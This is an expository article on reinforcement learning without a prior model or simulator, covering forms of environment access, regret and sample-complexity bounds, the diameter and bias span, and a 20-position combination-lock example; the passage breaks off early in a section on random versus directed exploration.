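# Reinforcement learning by trial and error alone, with no prior model and no simulator

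## What it means to learn with no model and no simulator

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well from the rewards its actions bring. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or the controller of a heating system, and its environment is everything outside it that its actions can affect. Most agents in published work can practise millions of times in a simulator or have a technician who puts them back at the start after a failed attempt. In the extreme case, the agent has no such help. It starts with no information about its environment, cannot rehearse and may be unable to start over, so everything it learns requires at least one real action with real results. Kakade (2003) called this the "purest reinforcement learning setting" in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on how much experience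 learning requires. He also called it the most challenging, because the agent must cope with whatever mistakes it makes while it is still learning.

### The basic terms

Suppose an engineer puts a delivery robot in an office building to carry parcels from the mail room to people's desks. The robot has no map of the building. At any moment it is in some *state*, such as being by the third-floor lift with one parcel on board and the battery at 40 per cent. It picks an *action*, such as rolling forward or calling the lift, and then moves to a new state. This *transition* may depend partly on chance, because the lift sometimes fails to come. After each transition the robot receives a *reward*, a number that is 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for any other step. The aim is to get the largest total reward over the long run, so a step that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one if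 it leads towards a desk.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the robot can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

That total needs a *horizon*, a limit on how far ahead rewards count. One convention divides the robot's experience into *episodes* of $H$ steps, each beginning in a starting state, and adds up the rewards within an episode. Another lets the run continue forever but multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. Distant rewards then count for almost nothing, so discounting also creates a horizon. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, put its length at about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, times a logarithm that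 grows with the accuracy required. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, the largest possible total is 100, and everything beyond step 460 adds less than 1 to it. They also treat a third convention, the average reward per step. Early mistakes barely affect a long average, whereas under discounting the early steps count most and later success cannot make up for them.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines these ingredients into four mathematical objects: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and the reward function $R(s,a)$. The word "Markov" stands for a condition: what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and the earlier history makes no further difference. For the robot this means that the state has to include the battery level. If it consisted of the robot's location alone, the same action in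 the same corridor would work on one day and fail on another for a reason outside the description. With discounting, the best attainable values $V^*$ satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

In words, a state is worth as much as the best action available in it, and an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. A computer can, at least in principle, solve this equation given $P$ and $R$, but the new robot has neither.

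After a week the robot has found a route to the mail room that takes four minutes. There is also a corridor it has never entered, which might cut the trip to two minutes or might end at a locked door. Taking the familiar route is *exploitation*, and entering the corridor to see where it goes is *exploration*. As Kearns and Singh put the dilemma, an agent that explores too little may never arrive at the best behaviour, and an agent that explores too much will not earn a near-best reward in reasonable time. (The two usual measures of that cost are regret, the reward lost during learning, and sample complexity, the amount of experience needed.)

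Ordinary supervised learning, in which the learner gets a fixed set of labelled examples, doesn't have this dilemma. Kakade attributes the difference to the agent's influence on its own data, since the robot's choices determine what it observes. The robot sees the immediate reward of each step but gets no label marking the step as good or bad in the long run. Training and testing are also not clearly separated, so improving the policy often takes time away from using it.

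### Five forms of access to an environment

The difficulty of the robot's problem depends on both the building and how the robot may get information about it. Kakade's thesis distinguished several such forms of access, or "sampling models", and later work added the local reset. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Form of access | What the agent may ask for | Other names in the literature |
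|---|---|---|
| Known model | The probability of every next state, and the reward, for any state and action | Complete knowledge; the planning problem |
| Simulator | One sample outcome for any state and action it names | Generative model; global simulator; random access |
| Local reset | A fresh continuation from any state it has already visited | Local simulator; local access; local planning |
| Episodic reset | A new attempt from the starting state after a fixed number of steps | Online access; online reinforcement learning |
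| Unbroken interaction | The outcome of one action in the state where it now is | Online simulation model; single thread of experience; reset-free learning |

With a known model, there is nothing left to discover about the environment. Kakade's examples are board and computer games such as chess, Go and Tetris, where simple rules fix what each move does. The rules already determine which policy is best, and the difficulty is in computing it. A standard method, value iteration, starts by guessing that every state has value zero, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the results as new guesses and repeats. Each round shrinks the largest possible error by the factor $\gamma$. Chess and Go have far too many states for this, so programs have to approximate the solution.

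A simulator gives an agent less information than a model does, because each query returns only one possible next state and its reward. To estimate the probabilities, the agent has to repeat the query and count the results. A simulator still makes exploration much easier, since the agent can query a distant state without travelling there. But a simulator that can start from any state is often hard to build. *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (Yin, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that moves objects, where a state consists of the position, orientation and velocity of every object. If a planner chooses those values freely, it will often produce a physically impossible state, such as one object inside another, and no simulation can sensibly start from it.

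Their remedy was the local reset, which allows queries only at states that have already come up. Any program that can save and reload its internal state, such as a video game with save files, offers this. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) gives the episodic version, in which the agent may begin each new run from the usual start or from any state it has met before. An office building doesn't allow local resets, because nobody can restore the lift, the battery and the people in the corridor to exactly how they were earlier.

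Resetting the environment after each episode takes much more effort in a physical system than in software. In robotics, according to *Leave no Trace* (2017), a reset usually requires either a hand-written routine that drives the machine back to its starting position or a person who puts it there.

Without a person to reset it, the robot has to learn from unbroken interaction. It can find out what an action does only by taking it from where it is, and afterwards it is somewhere else. Kearns and Singh called this the standard model of learning, in which an agent "wanders continuously" in an unknown environment. They regarded a reset as a modification that makes the problem easier. They had in mind earlier work by Claude-Nicolas Fiechter, whose agent could return to a set of start states at any time. Kakade adopted the same strict setting and described it as one unbroken chain of experience.

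*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that learning over a single continuous lifetime is in some sense the field's default formulation, yet benchmark tasks seldom use it. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed a set of benchmark tasks without what it calls an "oracle reset" to fill that gap. However, *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that most algorithms trained in simulators follow a protocol that mimics learning in the real world, and never use the simulator's ability to go back to an earlier state. If an agent learned in a simulator, that is therefore weak evidence that its algorithm requires one. The simulator may have contributed a very large amount of easily collected experience.

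The ranking holds because an agent with stronger access can imitate one with weaker access. An agent with a known model can draw its own samples, one with a simulator can limit its queries to states it has already seen, and one with local resets can choose to reset only to the start. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of theoretical results, states that any result that holds for a single thread of experience therefore also holds for an agent with a generative model. The argument only partly covers the last step down the table, because an agent can ignore Fiechter's button but can't refuse a return that comes automatically every $H$ steps. Automatic returns also change the task, since nothing the agent does in one episode can worsen its starting position in the next.

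Another form of access, the *μ-reset*, does not fit neatly into the table. Also covered in Kakade's thesis, it lets the agent restart from a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution μ. The agent cannot choose the state, so a μ-reset is weaker than a simulator. But it can put the agent in states it has never reached on its own, which a local reset cannot do. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) therefore treats μ-resets and local resets as separate aids and defines "hybrid resets" for an agent that has both.

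### Terms that are easy to confuse

An agent that starts without a model can still learn one. *Model-free* describes algorithms that learn values or a policy directly, without estimating transition probabilities. Q-learning, the best-known example, keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each state. An agent with no prior model can use either a model-free or a model-based algorithm. R-MAX, a model-based algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, begins with no knowledge of transitions or rewards, counts what follows each action, and computes its policy from the resulting table. An agent with a simulator can also use a model-free algorithm. In 1999, Kearns and Singh analyzed Q-learning with a generative model, where the agent can query any action in any state but still builds no table of probabilities.

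Learning *from scratch* means learning without human data or pre-training, but a program that learns this way can still have very strong access to its environment. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. But it had the rules, so at every move it could try out continuations in a perfect copy of the game, take them back and try others. Mhammedi and colleagues count AlphaGo and its successors among the systems with local simulator access, and point out that these systems use it at test time as well as in training. Such a program is near the top of the table, and its success is weak evidence of how well a robot would do in an unmapped building.

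In the opposite case, the agent has human help but no ready-made simulator. Kakade describes a project by Bagnell and Schneider in which a pilot flew a real helicopter by remote control. The researchers then fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics to the recorded flights and used it for planning. Because the pilot was an expert, they got data from flying conditions they could not otherwise have sampled.

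Bagnell and Schneider's controller is also an example of *offline* learning in the usual sense, in which the learner works from a fixed record of past experience and cannot collect more. An *online* learner collects its own experience as it learns. Both words have several other uses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe standard online learning as episodic, with a return to the start after every attempt. Kakade's "online simulation model" allows no resets, and by "offline" access he means practice in a simulator away from the real environment. Yin and colleagues apply the words to planning. An online planner may use the simulator while it is acting, and an offline planner may use it only during training. A theorem about "online reinforcement learning" may therefore assume resets or do without them, and readers can tell which only from the stated protocol.

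The *dynamics* are the transition probabilities. An agent may know the reward function without knowing the dynamics, or the reverse. The delivery robot's owner can specify the exact reward for each delivery and leave the robot to learn where the corridors lead. A heating controller with a perfect physical model of a house may still have to learn which temperatures the occupants like.

In many treatments, including the survey by Long and Han (2023), *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, both the reward function and the transition dynamics are unknown. There is usually more to learn about the dynamics. For example, an environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 rewards and 40,000 transition probabilities. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) have their agent learn the reward function, but note that their results would be the same if the agent knew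 it from the start for the states and actions it is aware of.

### What even this agent has at the start

The designers of an agent that learns from unbroken interaction still give it a list of actions, a reward signal, and observations that let it tell one state from another. The usual theory also assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed while the agent learns them. Some algorithms require more information. Kearns and Singh first prove their main theorem for an agent that is given the best achievable return, then show how to remove this requirement. Brafman and Tennenholtz essentially assumed that R-MAX was given the number of states, the number of actions and the largest possible reward.

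Halpern and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent has a full list of its actions. Their examples are a first-time player who does not realise that a video game responds to eye movements, and a humanoid robot with more than 20 degrees of freedom, whose designers can program only a few useful motions by hand. The agent in their model starts with some of the actions and has one special action, *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged and sometimes reveals an action it was unaware of. Whether the agent can learn to act near-optimally, and how fast, depends on the probability of such a discovery and on how that probability changes with the number of failed attempts. It rises with each failure for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because less of the surface remains, but it may fall for someone looking for a proof, because each failure makes it likelier that no proof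 exists. If the probability is too low, the agent can never learn to act near-optimally. If it is somewhat higher, learning is possible but may take exponential time, and if it is high enough, polynomial time suffices. The agent does not need to know how many actions or states there are. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) replaces this random discovery with help from an expert, whose advice brings unforeseen factors to the agent's attention.

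Other theories drop the assumption that the agent can tell states apart. In a *partially observable* MDP, an observation may fit several states, as when two floors of the office building look identical. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, study this problem when interaction is never reset, which they call the most realistic setting of all. Their method obtains near-optimal average reward if the environment is connected, using a strategy that approximately imitates a reset. The *Block MDP*, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues study, is a milder case. The agent still never observes the underlying state, but each observation can come from only one state. For example, camera images of a corridor vary with the light and the people in it, but each image can come only from that corridor. The agent has to learn which images come from the same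 state.

The agent may also lack a reward signal. In the *reward-free* setting, which *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs* (2022) mentions as a harder variant of the online problem, the agent explores first and learns only afterwards what is rewarded. A robot outside the laboratory may have no reward signal at all, because no instrument measures its success. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a user supplies images of the desired outcome, and a classifier learns from them to judge whether the robot has reached it. The learning system then generates its own reward, though a person still has to indicate the goal.

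### A lock with twenty positions

The combination lock is a standard environment for testing exploration, and a small one is enough to compare the forms of access numerically. The agent starts at position 1 of 20. Each position has two buttons. The correct one moves the agent to the next position, and the wrong one moves it to a dead state, where it stays whatever it presses. The correct button at position 20 opens the lock and gives a reward of 1. All other presses give 0. The 20 positions, the dead state and the open lock make 22 states.

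The same button at the same position always has the same effect. The agent can see which position it is in and can recognise the dead state. The correct buttons follow no pattern, so knowing the first twelve does not help the agent predict the thirteenth. Where there are episodes, each lasts 20 presses and the correct buttons stay the same across episodes, so the best policy earns exactly 1 per episode.

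This is the lock from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), with the horizon set to 20. Researchers have made harder versions. In *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019), the effect of an action flips with probability 0.1, the observations contain random noise, and one variant gives small rewards that draw the agent towards the dead states. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a pair of locks, one with a reward of 0.25 and the other with a reward of 1, so an agent may settle for the smaller reward. In an easier type, a wrong press sends the agent back to the first position, and no state is dead.

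For the plain 20-step lock, a known model is the list of correct buttons. With a simulator, the agent can test what the left button does at position 13 before it has ever got past position 1. With local resets, it has to reach position 13 first, but after a wrong press there it can resume from 13. With episodic resets, the same wrong press leaves it in the dead state until the episode ends, and it then starts again at position 1. In unbroken interaction, it stays in the dead state permanently.

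## How the cost of exploration is measured, and how low it can go

Researchers measure the reward lost to exploration in several ways, and an agent that does well by one measure can do badly by another. They have also proved lower bounds on this loss that no algorithm can stay below in every environment of a given size.

### Regret, bad steps and finished policies

*Regret* is the reward an optimal policy would have collected minus the reward the agent did collect. Where experience comes in episodes, the regret after $K$ episodes is

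$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V^*(s^k)-V^{\pi_k}(s^k)\Big)$$

Here $s^k$ is the starting state of episode $k$, $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent follows in it, and $V$ is the expected total reward of the episode. Unbroken interaction has no episodes to compare. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore take the best long-run average reward per step, $\rho^*$, as the standard. If the agent receives reward $r_t$ at step $t$, its regret after $T$ steps is

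$$\Delta(T)=T\rho^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

An agent that never learns loses about the same amount on every step, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ instead, it comes to 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, and the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Regret is harder to define sensibly when rewards are discounted. Jaksch and colleagues discuss an earlier definition that compares the agent with an optimal policy only in the states the agent passes through. When $\gamma=0$, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has zero regret by that definition, even if it never reaches the states with large rewards.

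Kakade counted bad steps instead of adding up lost reward. The count needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A step is bad if the reward the agent can expect from that point on, given how it is actually going to behave, falls short of the best attainable by more than $\varepsilon$. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, write the count as

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{1}\big[V^*(h_t)-V^{\mathcal A}(h_t)>\varepsilon\big]$$

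where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $\mathcal A$ is the agent's algorithm, and the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. The *sample complexity of exploration* is the smallest number $\Lambda$ such that $L$ exceeds $\Lambda$ with probability less than $\delta$, whichever environment the agent is in. The theory has to allow a small failure probability $\delta$ because an unlucky run of outcomes can mislead any agent. The sum has no end date, so a finite $\Lambda$ means that bad steps eventually stop, although nobody can say in advance when the last one will come.

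Kakade's upper bound on this number grows with $S^2A$, which is the number of transition probabilities in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions. His lower bound grows only with $SA$, which left open whether an agent must learn the whole environment model to act well. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gave upper and lower bounds for discounted problems that match up to logarithmic factors.

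Sometimes rewards during learning don't matter, as when a robot practises in a test hall before it goes to work. The natural measure is then the number of episodes $\tau$ before the agent can stop and hand over a policy $\hat\pi$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\big[V^*(s_1)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\le\varepsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) calls this best-policy identification and traces it to Fiechter's 1994 work. Reward-free exploration, in which the agent learns what is rewarded only after exploring, is more demanding because the inequality must hold for all reward functions at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is useful partly because designers often write reward functions by hand and revise them several times before the agent does what they intended.

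Two delivery robots show how much the choice of measure matters. Each makes one round per episode, and the best route earns 1 per round. Robot A spends its first 100 rounds mapping every corridor and delivers nothing, then takes the best route every time. On its first round, Robot B finds a route that depends on an unreliable lift. It delivers on 95 of every 100 rounds and never tries another route.

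| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after 1,000 rounds | 100 | 50 |
| Regret after 10,000 rounds | 100 | 500 |
| Bad rounds with ε = 0.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Bad rounds with ε = 0.01 | 100 | All of them |
| Rounds before it can name a policy within 0.01 of the best | 100 | Never |
| Ready for a new reward after 100 rounds | Yes | No |

Robot B has lower regret until round 2,000 and higher regret after that. Under Kakade's count, the ranking depends on whether five failed deliveries in a hundred are tolerable. A company leasing a robot for a month could reasonably prefer a different one from a company buying a robot to use for ten years.

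### Why no agent can avoid the cost

The lower bounds all depend on how hard it is to tell two similar actions apart. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 half the time and another does so slightly more often. After $n$ presses, the observed success rate of a button is typically off by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. To detect a gap of 0.1, the agent needs an error well below 0.1, which takes on the order of $1/0.1^2=100$ presses, while a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000.

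An adversary could design an environment with $SA$ combinations of state and action that look alike, except that one is better by a small gap $g$. Nothing the agent learns about one combination helps it with another, so it has to try each about $1/g^2$ times, for a total of about $SA/g^2$ tries.

The regret bound follows from letting the adversary choose the gap. In $T$ steps the agent can try each combination about $T/(SA)$ times, enough to detect gaps larger than about $\sqrt{SA/T}$. The adversary sets the gap just below that, so the agent can't reliably find the better action and loses about $\sqrt{SA/T}$ on most of its $T$ steps, for a total regret of about $\sqrt{SAT}$. This gap is the worst case because the agent would find the better action sooner if the gap were wider and lose less by missing it if the gap were narrower.

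The argument also works without states. Lattimore and colleagues consider an agent that knows only that its environment is one of $N$ candidates, each of which may behave arbitrarily and depend on the whole history. Their algorithm makes about $N/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ bad steps, times logarithmic factors, and they prove that in general no algorithm can improve on more than those factors. The 20-step combination lock has $2^{20}$ possible codes, so treating each code as a separate candidate makes $N$ about a million. An agent that uses the lock's states has far less to learn, because there are only 44 combinations of state and button. If the set of candidates is infinite and too varied (in mathematical terms, not compact), in general no finite bound exists. An agent can therefore start without a model, but a guarantee about how fast it learns still requires some assumption about its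 environment.

### The episodic limit, and what it means in years

For episodic learning with a finite number of states, the sharpest general result comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that an optimistic model-based algorithm has regret of order

$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\;HK\Big\}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $K$ is the number of episodes, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The term $HK$ is trivial, since an agent can't lose more than the total reward available. Earlier work had already established a lower bound of the same form, so apart from logarithms and constants no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. If the agent is to lose at most $\varepsilon$ per episode on average, $\sqrt{SAH^3K}/K$ must be no larger than $\varepsilon$. This requires about

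$$K\approx\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes, or}\ \frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{steps.}$$

The same number of episodes is enough to output a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The three factors of $H$ have a rough explanation. Zhang and colleagues allow the transition probabilities to differ at each step of the episode, so an action can have different effects at step 3 and step 4. There are therefore $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step to test. In a hard environment, one good choice leads to a state where the agent collects rewards for the rest of the episode, worth up to about $H$. An action that raises the chance of getting there by $\varepsilon/H$ is therefore worth about $\varepsilon$, and detecting such a small difference in probability takes $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ tries. If each episode provides only about one useful try, the total is $SAH\times H^2/\varepsilon^2$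 episodes.

An environment with 1,000 states, 10 actions and episodes of 100 steps has a million combinations of state, action and step. If an error of 10 out of a possible 100 is acceptable, each combination needs about 100 tries, which makes $10^8$ episodes or $10^{10}$ steps. A physical machine that takes 10 steps a second would need $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years. If the acceptable error were 1, it would need about 3,200 years.

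The calculation leaves out constants and logarithms, which can be large. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the product under the square root also contains the fifth power of a logarithm. With the numbers above and a failure probability of 0.1, that factor alone is about 50 million, and it multiplies the number of episodes the theorem requires. The lower bound does not contain this factor. The 32 years is also a worst case, for an environment in which no two situations have anything in common. In a real building most corridors behave alike, and a robot that could use this similarity would learn much faster.

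The result still improved considerably on earlier algorithms, which reached the optimal rate only after a long initial period called burn-in. For the best of them, burn-in lasted about $\min\{SAH^5,S^3AH\}$ episodes, or $10^{12}$ in this example. Zhang and colleagues removed it, so their bound holds from the first episode.

Preparing for any reward takes even more episodes. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that their reward-free algorithm needs at most on the order of $(SAH^4/\varepsilon^2)(\log(1/\delta)+S)$ episodes. In the same example, that is about $10^{13}$ episodes, or roughly three million years. A better algorithm or a sharper proof might lower this bound, but the additional factor of $S$ has an intuitive explanation. An agent that doesn't know the reward in advance has to learn how likely each of the 1,000 next states is, rather than just how good each action's consequences are on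 average.

### The diameter

In unbroken interaction no reset limits how long the effects of a mistake can last. Jaksch and colleagues introduced the *diameter* to measure this:

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E\big[\tau(s'\mid\pi,s)\big]$$

Here $\tau(s'\mid\pi,s)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to reach $s'$ for the first time from $s$. The diameter $D$ is the longest average travel time from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each trip. If the office robot needs 300 steps on average to get from the basement store to the top-floor kitchen, and no other trip takes longer, the diameter is 300. An exploratory step can put the robot in the basement, and it may then need up to $D$ steps on average to return to where it can earn its usual reward.

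UCRL2, the algorithm in their paper, starts with only the lists of states and actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$ its regret satisfies

$$\Delta(T)\le 34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

They also show that, for any algorithm, some environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$ forces an expected regret of at least

$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$$

provided that $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D$ is at least $20\log_A S$ and $T$ is at least $DSA$.

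The environment behind the lower bound joins about $S/2$ copies of a two-state piece. One state gives a reward of 0 and the other gives a reward of 1. In either state, every action moves the agent to the other state with the same small probability $p$, except that in just one copy, the designer gives one action a slightly higher probability, $p+g$, of reaching the rewarding state. Moves between the states are rare, so the agent learns little from each try and needs about $p/g^2$ tries to recognise the better action. That action raises the average reward by about $g/(4p)$. If the designer again chooses $g$ to be just too small to detect, the regret is about $\sqrt{SAT/p}$. Moving between the states takes $1/p$ steps on average, which is proportional to the diameter $D$, and this is why the bound depends on $D$.

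Jaksch and colleagues state their constants, so we can calculate how much the constants matter. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 100, a tolerated loss of 0.1 per step and a failure probability of 0.1, their guarantee requires about $10^{18}$ steps, or three billion years at 10 steps a second. Without the constants and the logarithm, the same formula gives 32,000 years. The lower bound, with its factor of 0.015, does not rule out success within a million steps, or about 28 hours. Such theorems describe how the number of steps needed grows when an environment gets larger or harder to cross, but they are poor guides to how long a particular machine will take.

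The upper bound also grows faster than the lower one, because it contains $DS$ where the lower one contains $\sqrt{DS}$. Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound had the right exponents. They also asked whether a smaller quantity could replace the diameter, and much of the later work on unbroken interaction has addressed that question.

### Bounds that adapt to the problem

Few environments are as hard as the ones in the lower-bound proofs. One way to account for this is to measure the gap $g$ in average reward between the best policy and the next best. The expected regret of UCRL2 eventually grows like $D^2S^2A\log(T)/g$, and a logarithm grows much more slowly than a square root. But the gap may be tiny, and the agent doesn't know it in advance.

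Chance is another source of difficulty. Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, measure it by taking, for every state, action and step, the variance of the immediate reward plus the variance of the best attainable value in the next state. The largest of these sums is $\mathbb Q^*$. Their algorithm, EULER, is for episodic tasks whose rules stay the same throughout the episode, and its regret is at most of order

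$$\sqrt{\mathbb Q^*SAT}+S^{3/2}AH^2\big(\sqrt S+\sqrt H\big)$$

where $T=KH$ is the total number of steps. EULER does not need to know $\mathbb Q^*$. In a deterministic environment $\mathbb Q^*$ is zero and the first term disappears. If the total reward in an episode can never exceed 1, as when the agent earns a single point for reaching a goal, a related bound has a first term of $\sqrt{SAK}$, which doesn't depend on the length of the episode at all.

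In the worst case, the first term of EULER's bound for fixed rules becomes $\sqrt{HSAT}$, and a lower bound of the same form exists. Based on that term alone, the 32-year example would need a million episodes, or about 116 days. EULER doesn't guarantee this figure because, with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the second term of its bound is about $1.3\times10^{11}$, more than all the reward available in the first billion episodes. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm also works when the rules are fixed, so these formulas put the requirement for such an environment somewhere between 116 days and 32 years, ignoring constants and logarithms.

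Zhang and colleagues show that their own algorithm also adapts, with regret that shrinks when the best policy earns little in total, when it incurs little cost, or when there is little randomness. In the last two cases a term of order $SAH^2$ remains, which they prove is unavoidable across the whole class of environments they consider. For the 20-step lock, which involves no chance, this term is $22\times2\times20^2=17{,}600$. Since each failed episode adds 1 to the regret, the bound allows about 17,600 failures, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent that remembers its wrong presses fails at most 20 times. The bound is much looser because it has to cover many environments that are much less orderly than the lock.

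### Recent results for unbroken interaction

The *bias span* has largely replaced the diameter. Two starting states may lead to the same long-run average reward, but one may give the agent a head start because it is nearer to the rewards. The optimal bias $h^*(s)$ measures this head start for each state $s$, and its span $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$ is the difference between its largest and smallest values. A storeroom that takes 10,000 steps to find makes the diameter large, but it hardly affects the span if the robot can leave it quickly and has no reason to go there.

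*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) presents an algorithm intended to reach the lower bound in terms of the span and run in reasonable time. The algorithm also allows *weakly communicating* environments, in which some states may be impossible to return to under any policy, while all the others can be reached from one another. UCRL2 fails when it can never reach some states, because it assumes that such a state gives the maximum reward and that some action has a very small chance of leading there. No finite number of failed attempts can rule this out.

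The agent normally doesn't know the span and can't always learn it. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) constructs two environments that differ by a tiny change in one reward or transition. This change makes a different policy optimal and sharply changes the span. To estimate the span tightly, the agent would have to tell the two environments apart. The difference between them can be arbitrarily small, so there is no upper limit on the number of samples needed.

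In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) work out how much not knowing the span adds to an agent's regret. Their algorithms achieve the best possible worst-case regret for average reward, and nearly constant regret in deterministic environments. Not knowing the span increases the lower-order terms, which dominate early in learning. An agent that knows the span can keep these terms to about $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)\,S^2A$. Without that knowledge, no algorithm can get below about $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^2SA$, and theirs achieves $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^2S^3A$. Doubling the span therefore doubles these terms for an agent that knows it and quadruples them for one that doesn't.

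*Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (Ju and Lan, 2025) considers discounted rewards and an agent that learns from a single stream of experience, improving its policy gradually. Earlier guarantees for such methods contained a factor for the difficulty of reaching all states, which could be arbitrarily large because it depended on the policies the algorithm happened to try. Ju and Lan replace it with one that depends only on the environment. The number of samples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, whereas a straightforward use of random exploratory actions in policy-gradient methods gave $1/\varepsilon^4$. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as much experience instead of 10,000 times as much. They assume that some optimal policy visits the environment thoroughly enough on its own, which excludes tasks where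 the best behaviour is to find one good spot and stay there.

Machines with continuous positions and speeds have infinitely many states, so bounds in terms of $S$ are useless for them. Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, study such systems without resets and obtain regret of order $\sqrt{d_uNp}$, where $N$ is the number of steps, $d_u$ is the number of control inputs and $p$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the family of models the agent learns from. For a robot arm with seven motors and a model with a million parameters, the average loss per step falls to order 1 after about seven million steps, or eight days at 10 steps a second, again ignoring constants. This is far less than 32 years, but it rests on stronger assumptions. One of the models in the family must describe the machine at least approximately, and the agent must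 be able to identify that model from how the machine responds to small random variations in the controls.

### Costs outside the formulas

All these measures depend only on the reward signal. If a robot arm breaks its gripper, the damage counts only to the extent that it lowers later rewards. Motor wear over $10^{10}$ steps and injuries to passers-by don't count unless the designer anticipated them and added a penalty.

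Adding penalties weakens the guarantees. The bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, and Jaksch and colleagues note that regret grows in proportion to the range of rewards. If a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 and a delivery earns a reward of 1, the regret bound becomes about a thousand times larger, and the number of steps needed for the same accuracy becomes about a million times larger. Regret also adds all losses together, so one crash counts the same as a thousand missed deliveries.

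Most bounds assume that no mistake is permanent. Episodic bounds rely on the reset, and bounds for average reward usually require a finite diameter or a similar condition. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) states that its assumption rules out "getting trapped in a bad state". In the lock without resets, the learner cannot leave the dead state, so the diameter is infinite and Jaksch and colleagues' upper bound gives no information.

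Kakade's count needs no such assumption, but only because it compares the agent's policy with the best one available from its current state. He pointed out that his guarantee of a good policy covers only the states the agent visits. An agent that presses the wrong button at position 1 of the lock takes one bad step and enters the dead state, where every policy is worth 0. Whatever it does from then on is optimal, so its total stays at one.

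## Random exploration and directed exploration

An agent that starts without a model needs a rule for choosing which unfamiliar action to try. The simplest rule is to choose at random. *Directed exploration* keeps a record of what the agent has tried and uses it to steer the agent towards what it hasn't. The best directed methods have regret close to the lower bounds, whereas the regret of random exploration can exceed them by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

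### The lock, solved at random and by plan

If the 20-step combination lock resets after every 20 presses, a wrong press wastes at most the rest of the episode. An agent that presses buttons at random opens the lock only if all 20 presses are correct, which has a probability of $1/2^{20}$. On average it needs 1,048,576 episodes, or about 21 million presses. At one press per second, that takes 243 days, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it takes longer.

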